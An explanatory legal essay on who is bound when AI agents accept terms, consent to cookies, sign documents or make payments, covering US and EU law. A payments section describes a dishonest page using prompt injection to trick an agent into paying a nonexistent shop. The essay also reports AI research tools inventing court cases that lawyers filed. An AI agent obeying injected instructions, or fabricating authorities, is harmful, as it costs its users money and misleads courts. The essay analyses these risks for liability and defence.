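Suppose the owner of a small American bakery tells an agent to buy a replacement motor for her dough mixer for no more than $400. The agent finds one for $360 and ticks "I agree" at the checkout. The terms require all disputes to go to arbitration. They also include an indemnity, a promise that the buyer will cover the seller's losses if someone else sues over the motor. The motor later overheats and burns a visitor, who sues the seller. The seller demands that the baker pay its legal costs and insists on arbitration when she objects.

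*Contracting By Agent*, by the lawyer Patel (2026), discusses a similar order, in which a company's purchasing agent accepts new limits on a supplier's liability without human review. Patel argues that most such disputes will depend on who acted and with what authority. But even if a court found that the agent had permission to buy the motor, it might still have to decide which terms applied to the purchase.

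The baker gave the agent *actual authority* to do what she asked and whatever that reasonably required. Most online shops require buyers to accept their terms, so permission to buy probably includes permission to accept ordinary ones. Arbitration clauses are common in American terms of sale, and in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court stopped Kentucky's courts from requiring a power of attorney to mention arbitration specifically before a representative could agree to it. The baker would therefore have trouble arguing that the agent needed special permission to accept arbitration. She has a better argument against the indemnity, which is unusual in a $360 purchase and could cost her many times the price of the motor. Patel notes that the more an agent can choose for itself, the harder it is to treat its principal as having agreed to the legal terms attached to its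 choice.

If the agent went beyond its instructions, the seller could rely on *apparent authority*. A principal may be liable for an unauthorised act when her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that her representative had permission. Suppose the baker had privately told a human buyer never to accept an indemnity, and the buyer accepted one of a kind that buyers commonly accept. A seller who didn't know about the instruction could usually still hold the baker to the indemnity.

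The doctrine fits an AI agent less well, because a seller who thinks the baker herself is at the keyboard has no belief about anyone's authority to act for her. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. The seller's simplest argument is therefore that the baker used a tool and its click was hers. This argument is awkward for a shop whose terms forbid agents, because the shop would be using an agent's click to prove that the customer accepted the ban.

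The baker could also argue that she had no notice of the terms, because the seller displayed them clearly, but to a program rather than to her. Agency law often treats a principal as knowing what her representative learned while working for her. If courts extended that rule to AI agents, the baker might count as better informed than most people who click for themselves, even though she never saw the page, because her agent may have processed every word.

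Patel thinks the baker's absence could instead help her attack the terms as *unconscionable*, or too unfair to enforce. US courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and unfair terms. Companies have generally answered complaints about the process by pointing out that the customer had a chance to read the terms and went ahead. That answer is weaker when the customer never visited the page. But the baker chose not to be there, and she could have told the agent to show her any unusual terms. As Patel acknowledges, the baker's absence also doesn't make the terms themselves less fair, so she would still have to show that the indemnity was one-sided.

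Mistake is probably her weakest argument. The agent bought the right motor within the budget, and courts rarely excuse people who failed to find out what they were agreeing to. Her argument would be stronger if the agent had misread the indemnity and the seller had known that agents often did so.

Courts do not yet seem to have ruled on a case like this one, or settled whether a user has notice of terms that their AI agent read, or whether an agent's authority to buy includes authority to accept an unusual indemnity. Arbitration may delay the answers. A US court normally decides whether the parties made any agreement to arbitrate, but it often leaves complaints about the rest of the contract to an arbitrator, whose private ruling sets no precedent.

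If the baker loses, she may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. But she probably clicked to accept the developer's terms herself, and Proskauer found that developers of early agent products used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did and to ask users to indemnify them.

Proving what the terms were is also difficult. Several sets may apply to one purchase, including those of the shop, the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's developer, and the shop may have changed its terms between the baker's instruction and the agent's click. Patel advises companies to save the exact terms in force at the time of sale and to keep separate records of what the user instructed, what the system inferred and what the agent accepted. A seller whose only record is a log entry reading "terms accepted" may be unable to show what the buyer is supposed to have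 agreed to.

### Cookie banners and privacy consent

Consent to the use of personal data is harder to delegate than agreement to a contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Companies don't need consent for every use of data. A shop can use a customer's address to deliver an order, for example, because the contract requires it. But websites need consent to store cookies that aren't strictly necessary, such as those that track people for advertising, which is why European visitors see so many banners.

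In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent to cookies. A user who leaves the tick in place may not have read the accompanying information, or even noticed the box. In contract law, by contrast, failing to read the terms usually doesn't stop a buyer from being bound by them.

An agent comparing the prices of motors might press "Accept all" on a cookie banner because that is the quickest way to reach the page. The banner may list hundreds of advertising companies, and the website will record that the visitor agreed to all of them. The person who sent the agent knows none of this. Even if she told the agent to deal with any pop-ups, that instruction is probably too general to count as specific and informed consent. The website is wrongly attributing the agent's consent to her, and it bears the legal risk because it would be tracking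 her without a valid basis.

Refusing cookies is much easier to delegate than consenting to them. A website doesn't need proof of an informed choice to leave someone's data alone, so an agent that rejects every optional cookie creates no legal problem. Detailed instructions might also be enough for consent if the person knows which companies will use the data and for what. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people record their cookie choices once, for example in a browser, and requiring websites to follow them automatically. That would be a form of delegation, although the software would only pass on a choice the person had already made.

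### The EU's proposed rules for shopping agents

The EU is considering rules for purchases that are written with agents in mind. The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November, and it is not yet law. EU countries currently apply a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices through 27 sets of national rules. The Act would replace that directive with one regulation that applies directly across the EU. According to Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, the law professor Christoph Busch argued in 2025 that the Act should not assume that a human always carries out the transaction.

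Article 26 deals with software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that the rule applies to any business that offers consumers such a system, including a shop with its own assistant. When consumers first use the agent, they must choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria they set (such as a price above a chosen limit), or let the agent buy without asking. They can change this setting at any time. If the agent has to ask, it must first show key information, including the price and the seller's identity, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Dolejš also reports one law firm's view that the definition may cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

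If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has chosen otherwise. Legal 500 compares this rule to a human agent's duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscription could buy on its own, while one funded by commission would have to stop at each sponsored purchase. The rule addresses Proskauer's worry about agents that favour their developer's partners, but a commission-funded agent could show so many confirmation prompts that consumers approve them out of habit, as users of coding agents do.

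Breaking these rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply twelve months after it enters into force. Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 relaxes some information duties when both sides use automated systems.

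In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, Busch welcomes the new rules on shopping agents because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied with the proposal as a whole and objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it leaves too much of the work to users. The three settings are open to that criticism because consumers must choose how far to trust an agent before they have seen it buy anything.

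The proposal may also leave it partly unclear who is bound. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a think tank paper from July 2026, had asked policymakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid, and found that existing rules give little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Article 26 mainly regulates the company that supplies the agent, and fining it wouldn't necessarily release the customer from a contract with a seller who had done nothing wrong. The proposal's recitals confirm that people keep their consumer rights when they use an agent. In the EU these include a right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which would deal with many mistaken orders. The baker would not have this right even in the EU, because she was buying for her business.

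### Does the law already cope?

Patel expects judges to apply existing contract rules to AI agents and sees no need for a special law of AI contracts. Four UK regulators also start from existing law in a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. Existing law is probably enough for most purchases, because they never lead to a dispute.

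On the other view, treating a click as informed agreement was always a weak fiction, and the agent's click exposes it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. Courts had enforced online terms because buyers had an opportunity to read them, even though almost nobody did. A buyer who uses an agent may not have that opportunity.

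The first view seems right about the goods and the price, because the principal asked for the purchase and UETA was written for this kind of transaction. The second view is more convincing about the fine print. The baker did not choose the indemnity in any ordinary sense, though the same would be true if she had clicked the box herself.

Agents could make the fiction less necessary, because they can read terms that people don't. If the baker's agent had told her, "This seller wants you to pay its legal costs if someone else sues. Buy anyway?", her answer would have been better evidence of agreement than most clicks. The warning would also have weakened her excuse that she didn't know about the indemnity. As agents that can give such warnings become common, courts may expect people to use them.

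## What does a signature prove when nobody read the document?

Long before anyone could click "I agree", English courts were holding people to documents they hadn't read. In *L'Estrange v. Graucob* (1934), a café owner had bought a cigarette machine that didn't work. The sales agreement she had signed excluded, in very small print, any promise that it didn't state. The court held that her signature bound her whether or not she had read the agreement.

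### Evidence, warning and form

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained why the law asks for signatures and similar formalities in *Consideration and Form* (1941). Courts worry that witnesses may lie or be mistaken about a promise, and that people make promises on impulse. In a passage reprinted in *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller points out that both worries concern how someone made a promise rather than what they promised, so a formality such as a seal can address them.

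Lawyers usually credit Fuller with identifying three functions of formalities. The *evidentiary function* leaves proof that a particular person agreed to particular words. The *cautionary function* makes people stop and think before committing themselves. The *channelling function* offers a recognisable form, such as a signed lease, for acts people want to be legally binding. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an online law casebook, counts deterrence as a fourth function, separate from caution.

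A formality can keep its legal effect after it stops making people think before they sign. In a 1982 article quoted by CALI, the law professor Melvin Eisenberg wrote that the ritual of sealing a document with hot wax once ensured both proof and deliberation. Printers later replaced the wax with the letters "L.S.", and few signers knew what the letters meant. By 1982, about two-thirds of US states had passed laws changing the rule that a seal makes a promise binding.

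### Signing with a cryptographic key

A digital signature can be better evidence than ink. Software first reduces the document to a short fingerprint called a hash, then uses the signer's private key to calculate the signature:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the document)

Anyone with the matching public key can check a digital signature. If someone changes a payment in the signed document from $900 to $9,000, the document's hash changes and the check fails. A handwritten signature on the last page of a contract doesn't protect the earlier pages in this way.

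A valid digital signature shows that a particular private key was used to sign exactly this document. Linking the key to a person takes other evidence, such as a certificate from a company that checked the owner's identity. If the owner gives the key to an agent, it can sign a thousand documents overnight, and each will pass the same check as a document she had read carefully. Signing also no longer serves as a warning to her that she is making a commitment, because she takes no part in it.

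Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes this problem in decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain. A website prepares a transaction, and the user approves it by signing with a private key. An agent told to lend a sum at a target return may carry out a series of transactions that its user never specified. Banks and conventional exchanges know who holds each account, but these websites usually don't, so a valid signature may not identify anyone. Cahill advises people who deploy agents to assume they could bear all the consequences, including unplanned ones.

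### How much control the signer needs

Most everyday electronic signatures in the United States need no cryptographic key. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) explains that even a click on "Purchase" may count as a signature, subject to the usual rules on notice and agreement. A typed name can also count if the person meant it as a signature. This follows older court practice. According to *Manuscript signatures*, a chapter in a legal textbook, judges generally assessed handwritten signatures by the functions they performed.

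The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 distinguishes several levels of electronic signature. At the lowest level, a typed name is enough, and a court may not reject it just because it is electronic. An *advanced* signature must identify the signer and reveal any later change to the document. It must also be made with data, normally a private key, that the signer can keep under their "sole control" with a high level of confidence. A *qualified* signature also requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

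Under the regulation, only a human being can be a signatory. A company uses an *electronic seal* instead, which shows that a document came from the company but not that any individual approved it. The company must control the seal, but the requirement doesn't specify "sole" control. A seal is therefore a more accurate label than a signature for the output of a program that issues ten thousand invoices a night.

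If a freelancer gave an agent the PIN for her qualified signature, she would probably no longer have sole control of it, but the signatures would still pass the technical check. The regulation says that the signing device must not prevent the document from being shown to the signer beforehand, but it doesn't require the signer to look at it.

### Witnesses and notaries

The law still favors in-person signing for some documents. UETA and the E-SIGN Act, the US statutes that support electronic contracts, both exclude wills. A will takes effect after the person who made it has died and can no longer explain what they meant, so courts have more reason to insist on formalities.

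According to Patterson's *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law* (2026), a will made in England in June 2026 still had to be a physical document that met the requirements of the Wills Act 1837. The Act requires two witnesses, present at the same time. It allows someone else to sign for the person making the will, but only in that person's presence and at their direction. An agent may draft a will, but it can't replace any of these people.

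Courts have applied the rules on witnessing wills strictly. In *Pryor v. Pryor* (1860), a man wanted his son-in-law to witness his will, but the son-in-law was away, so the man's daughter signed her husband's name. The court rejected the will because she had not meant the signature as her own, even though she was present and could have been a witness herself.

In May 2025 the Law Commission recommended allowing electronic wills if people use "a reliable system" to keep them secure, Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law* reports. Patterson explains that the system would have to link each signature to its signer at the moment of signing, distinguish the will from any copies, and stop unauthorised people from altering or destroying it. The two witnesses would still have to be present. A typed name or a pasted image of a signature wouldn't be enough, and the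 Commission doubted whether even a qualified signature would be. Patterson concludes that the infrastructure the Commission specified doesn't exist yet.

Witnesses to a will don't have to read it. They can confirm that a particular person signed it in front of them, which makes forgery harder and gives the signer a moment to reflect. A notary, an official who authenticates signatures, does a similar job for sworn statements. Their presence protects nobody unless they watch the signing, and even then they can't vouch for what the signer understood.

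### Robo-signing

Staff at large US mortgage companies signed hundreds of thousands of foreclosure documents that they hadn't checked. In many states, a lender must go to court before it can take a borrower's house. An employee would often swear in an *affidavit*, a written statement made under oath, that the company held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on the payments. Courts routinely decided these cases from the documents without a trial, so they relied on the employee having checked the records and on a notary having watched the employee sign.

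The practice became a national scandal in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, sworn testimony raised doubts about whether signers knew the facts they attested to, and several large companies temporarily halted foreclosure sales. Bank of America suspended its court foreclosures in early October. On 18 October it announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

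*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, found that the bank's incomplete records showed 809,000 signed documents in the two years to September 2010. The ten busiest signers had each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Spread evenly over about 500 working days, 78,000 documents would be 156 a day, or roughly one every three minutes. Many of these signers also had other work to do.

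Many signers checked only that the document named them as the signer. One former employee described signing stacks of documents 12 to 18 inches high without reviewing them, and others admitted to signing during unrelated meetings. A manager testified that a vice president had told her the information was already verified, so she only had to "locate the sticky in which it had Sign Here and sign my name." Quality control staff mainly checked whether the name stamps were straight and legible. Employees said they relied on a system to get the facts right, but none could effectively describe it. Notaries routinely certified signatures they hadn't witnessed.

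Bank of America wasn't unusual. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), the Federal Reserve, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision examined 14 companies that handled more than two-thirds of US mortgages. They found that signers often hadn't personally checked their affidavits, some documents recorded oaths that nobody had administered, and most of the companies had improper notary practices.

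The regulators also looked at about 2,800 borrowers' files. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies had documents showing their right to foreclose. But some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. The sample was too small to show how common such cases were. Most of the affidavits may therefore have been right about the debt, but a judge could not tell from the signature which ones were wrong. A careful signer might have caught some of the exceptions, which was much of the reason for requiring a signer.

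On 9 February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with five companies. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists $20 billion of relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash. The settlement covered deceptive loan modification practices and other violations as well as robo-signing, and $1 billion of the cash settled a separate investigation of Bank of America and its subsidiary Countrywide. The companies also had to follow new standards meant to prevent robo-signing, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation and $5 million for some repeat violations, according to the Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* (2012). RISMedia's *Court Approves Historic $25 Billion Servicing Settlement* (2012) reports that a federal judge approved the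 settlement in early April.

This safeguard failed while people were still signing every page. If the banks had used AI agents instead, the courts would have lost little careful reading. An agent that compared each affidavit with the loan records might have found more mistakes than the staff did, although it couldn't have sworn an oath or been prosecuted for perjury. Agents would also have removed a practical limit on the number of documents. When foreclosures surged, Bank of America had to find more signers, and one employee testified that she was told to recruit them by email.

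### Lawyers' signatures and invented cases

US federal courts attach an explicit duty to a lawyer's signature. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. A judge can penalise a lawyer who didn't make that inquiry.

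A program can easily produce a signature. Another federal rule treats a typed name on a document filed through a lawyer's online account as the lawyer's signature, if the lawyer authorised the filing. A program with the login could type the name and submit the document, and if the lawyer had told it to, the lawyer would be responsible for the contents.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, which produced fake court decisions. That lawyer wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, but the passenger's two lawyers kept defending them. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently wrong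 with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions from around the world involving material invented by AI. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. These figures leave out invented cases that nobody noticed, and they don't show whether lawyers are becoming less careful, because the number of people using AI to prepare filings has probably grown too.

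Penalties have grown as well. *AI hallucinations in court* (heise online, 2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay more than $100,000 in sanctions, over twenty times the penalty in *Mata*.

Rule 11 doesn't make every signer read, but it works better than the foreclosure affidavits did. The name on the filing identifies someone who can lose money, clients or a licence to practise. The probability of detection, which is part of Surden's formula for deterrence, is also much higher. The other side has a strong incentive to look up citations and can find out in a few minutes that a case doesn't exist, whereas the facts behind a foreclosure affidavit were mostly in the bank's own files. The threat is weaker for people who represent themselves, since they have no licence to lose. Detection is also harder when the case is real but the AI system has misdescribed it, because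 somebody then has to read the decision.

Lawyers who buy a specialised research tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools made for legal research, though newer versions may do better. It also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who signs briefs without reading them could sign this statement unread too. But a specific statement about citations is a clearer warning than a signature line, and a lawyer who ignored it would find it harder to claim an honest misunderstanding.

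## Who bears the loss when an agent pays?

Whether a bank has to refund a payment usually depends on whether the customer authorised it. If a thief used her card, the bank normally has to return most or all of the money. If she made the payment herself, it normally doesn't. A payment by an AI agent fits neither case well, because the agent has its user's permission to spend money but may buy something she never wanted. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm article from 2026, says US payment law was designed for "a two-party world".

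Few people pay through agents yet. In September 2026 Visa's chief executive said people had adopted AI for shopping but not for payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that by late October Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected that number to double within months. The rules on who pays for mistakes will therefore probably matter much more in a year or two.

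### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains how much of an unauthorised transfer a customer may have to bear. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500. If she still hasn't told the bank 60 days after it sent a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, she has no protection against later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. The limits are the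 same even if she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on the card.

These limits don't apply if the customer gave someone else the means of access, such as a card or a code. The official comments give the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The customer is then "fully liable" unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. So the drafters considered people acting for the customer, but they had in mind someone she knew and could ask for the money back.

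It isn't clear whether software can be that person. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and its list of organisations doesn't include software. If an agent isn't a person, the exception wouldn't cover it, but a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is a tool, the customer probably made the payment herself. If the company running the agent made it, that company is a person, and the customer gave it access. She seems likely to bear the loss either way.

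### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. If someone else orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card, the customer owes nothing, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*.

On paper, the test of authority is less favourable to credit card customers. A debit card payment is authorised only if the user had actual authority, while a credit card payment is also authorised if the user had implied or apparent authority. Under the comments, a cardholder is also responsible for a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given.

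Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, even if they authorised the payment. The law firm Goodwin, in its June 2026 briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, expects customers to use this right when they dislike what an agent bought. In practice the seller bears the loss, because the card issuer reverses the original payment, which is called a *chargeback*. Sellers with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

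### Two-factor authentication in the EU

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive requires banks to check that the payer is taking part. Most electronic payments need two independent proofs from different categories: something the payer knows (a password), something she has (a phone) or something she is (a fingerprint). For online payments, banks must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee.

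If the bank should have required this check and didn't, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Otherwise she may lose up to €50 when someone uses a lost or stolen card, or the full amount if she was grossly negligent. Under the directive, a record of the card being used doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. This matters for agents because the bank's records may look the same whether the customer or her agent was shopping.

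An instruction such as "buy these boots when they drop below €100" has a price limit but no final price, and perhaps no seller. The customer therefore can't give the approval the directive describes until the agent has found the boots, and by then she may be asleep.

Card networks have a similar difficulty. FBT Gibbons explains that the networks divide payments into those a cardholder makes while present and those a merchant makes later under an earlier approval, such as a monthly subscription. An agent buying from a new shop fits neither category, because nobody is present and the customer has never approved that shop. The network's security check may also detect no typing or screen activity and require a one-time code. If nobody responds, the purchase fails even though the customer wanted it.

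### One $900 purchase, three ways

Suppose a man has $900 to buy a washing machine for a 24-inch gap in his kitchen. He could lose the money in three ways.

A thief might steal the man's debit card and use it to buy himself a machine. If the man noticed the loss on Monday, the thief used the card on Tuesday, and the man told the bank on Friday, the man would owe at most $50. If the thief waited until Thursday, the man could owe $500, provided the bank showed that an earlier report would have stopped the purchase. With a credit card, the man would owe no more than $50 in either case. The card networks usually waive even these amounts, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks.

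In the second case, the man's own agent buys a 27-inch machine. The shop described it accurately and delivered what the agent ordered. If he paid by debit card, Regulation E probably gives him no refund, because he authorised the agent to buy a washing machine. If he paid by credit card, he could refuse the delivery and dispute the charge as a purchase he never accepted. The shop might then lose the sale and the delivery costs, though it made no mistake.

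In the third case, a dishonest page uses prompt injection to trick the agent into paying a shop that doesn't exist. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a customer whom criminals trick into revealing his card details has not "furnished" them, so payments the criminals then make are unauthorised. If the agent entered the debit card details on the fake site and the criminals charged the card, the man could argue that they had tricked his agent in the same way. But if the agent sent them a bank transfer, no criminal initiated the payment. The bank could then compare the man to someone talked into sending money to a fraudster, which banks usually treat as an authorised payment.

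He would be better off with a credit card. Regulation Z's comments treat a transaction as unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud, even if that person did not first obtain the card from the customer. He could also complain that the machine never arrived.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | Customer usually owes $50 or less, or up to $500 if he reports late | Customer owes $50 or less | Customer usually owes €50 or less |
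| The agent bought the wrong machine | Customer probably bears the loss | Customer can dispute a purchase he didn't accept, at the seller's expense | Payment probably authorised, but he can usually cancel within 14 days |
| A dishonest page misled the agent | Unsettled, and may depend on who initiated the payment | Customer has a good claim | Depends on whether his instruction counts as consent to this payment |

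A refund in the third case may also depend on where he lives. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to refund consumers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into sending a bank transfer, even though the customer authorised the payment. The scheme doesn't cover cards, and it assumes the fraudster deceived a person. The UK Treasury has asked whether its payment rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and it had not published a response by mid-November, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that helps sellers fight chargebacks.

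### How much is settled?

Goodwin calls the question of whether the bank or the customer bears the loss "largely settled". It says a customer who lets a person or an AI system use her payment details must pay for whatever that person or system buys, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. It asks whether giving an agent access to an account triggers the exception in Regulation E, and what happens if someone takes control of the agent. It calls the position under Regulation Z "at best, unclear". In November 2026, Chargeflow looked for CFPB guidance on AI agents and found none.

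Goodwin is probably right about honest mistakes, such as the 27-inch machine, but its summary is too broad for fraud, because the official comments exclude access obtained through fraud or robbery. The CFPB also treats a payment as unauthorised when a hacker steals a customer's details from a company the customer had willingly shared them with. That example would fit a break-in at an agent's developer quite well, but it fits a misleading web page less well, since nobody steals anything from the developer.

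Goodwin suggests that banks could contractually restrict or forbid the use of their cards with agents. But the CFPB says that neither a contract nor a customer's negligence can increase her liability beyond what Regulation E allows. A bank could therefore close the account of a customer who used a forbidden agent, but it couldn't refuse to refund a theft just because she had used one.

Goodwin thinks the greater risk lies between the user and the company that provides the agent. Its example is an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user might say she obviously wanted a trip she could complete, and the company might reply that she never said so. An enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel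 Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Getting a provider to pay may be difficult. Participants at a 2025 meeting of the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would pursue small claims against providers, whose terms often require arbitration.

### Signed instructions

Payment companies are trying to make disputes over agents' purchases easier to resolve by recording what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed records called *mandates*. An intent mandate states what the user wants and the limits she sets, and a cart mandate lists the goods and the price. When the user is present, she can approve the cart herself. A newer version also supports purchases with no human present, according to Chargeflow, so the record of her earlier instructions has to replace her approval at checkout. Google gave the protocol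 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026.

If the man had signed a mandate for "a washing machine no wider than 24 inches, up to $900", anyone could see that the agent had exceeded it, and software might block the order before any money moved. If he had signed "a washing machine, up to $900", the record would support the shop. Most people probably don't list every condition that seems obvious to them. FBT Gibbons says mandates counter prompt injection by tying the purchase to the user's stated limits. Mandates should stop a dishonest page from selling him a $3,000 television, but not from offering him a $900, 24-inch washing machine that doesn't exist.

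Other designs limit what an agent can spend. A protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe gives the agent a token that works only at one shop and for one total, so the AI model never receives the card number. This reduces the damage an agent can do by mistake, but a customer whose agent never had her card details might argue that she didn't give it access to her account. The bank would reply that the token was a means of access, and Regulation E's definition seems broad enough to include it.

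In many products, the user must still approve each payment. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, requires a biometric check such as Face ID every time. Chargeflow reports that OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but hasn't given a date.

### Visa's rules for agents

Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow describes the version in Visa's rulebook of 24 October. A company offering a shopping agent must verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent before it stores her card details. Her instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only the criteria she set, and confirmation of the order must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify companies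 from the scheme.

The same Visa rules make the cardholder responsible for whatever the company's agent does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The rules therefore wrongly attribute the agent's act to the customer, whether or not she knew about it. Read literally, the clause applies even when the agent ignored her criteria and the company broke Visa's rules.

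The CFPB says card network rules may give customers more protection than Regulation E but can't reduce a bank's duties under it. If a payment is legally unauthorised, the bank still has to apply the $50 and $500 limits, regardless of Visa's clause. The clause is more likely to matter when the law is unclear, or when a customer relies on the network's more generous promises.

The new rules also don't create a special procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish notes that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides include a category for these disputes or a place to submit the user's instructions as evidence. The payment processor Worldpay finds, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, that the question of how sellers, banks and agent companies should divide a loss that isn't plain fraud remains largely unresolved. A bank employee handling the complaint about the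 27-inch machine would have to fit it into a category written for human shoppers, perhaps without seeing the mandate.

All of these protections depend on how the agent pays. Some new systems let agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. One such system, Coinbase's x402, settles payments instantly and gives customers no right to reverse them, according to FBT Gibbons. An agent told to find the lowest total price might choose such a system to save a dollar in fees, and its user might not learn that she had given up her right to a refund until she needed one.

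### Recognising a customer's face or voice

A bank can treat a customer and a thief differently only if it can tell them apart. US banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that they know who she is. An agent can fill in the form, but the account has to belong to a person or an organisation. A branch clerk could once compare the applicant with her passport photo, but online, software often compares the photo with a selfie or a short video. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people or documents.

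Some banks also identify customers by voice over the phone. This check was fallible before AI could copy a voice well. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got into his HSBC account by imitating him, succeeding on the eighth attempt. In 2023 a journalist used an AI-generated copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. Both were tests by people with permission, so they show that the check can fail but not how often criminals get past it.

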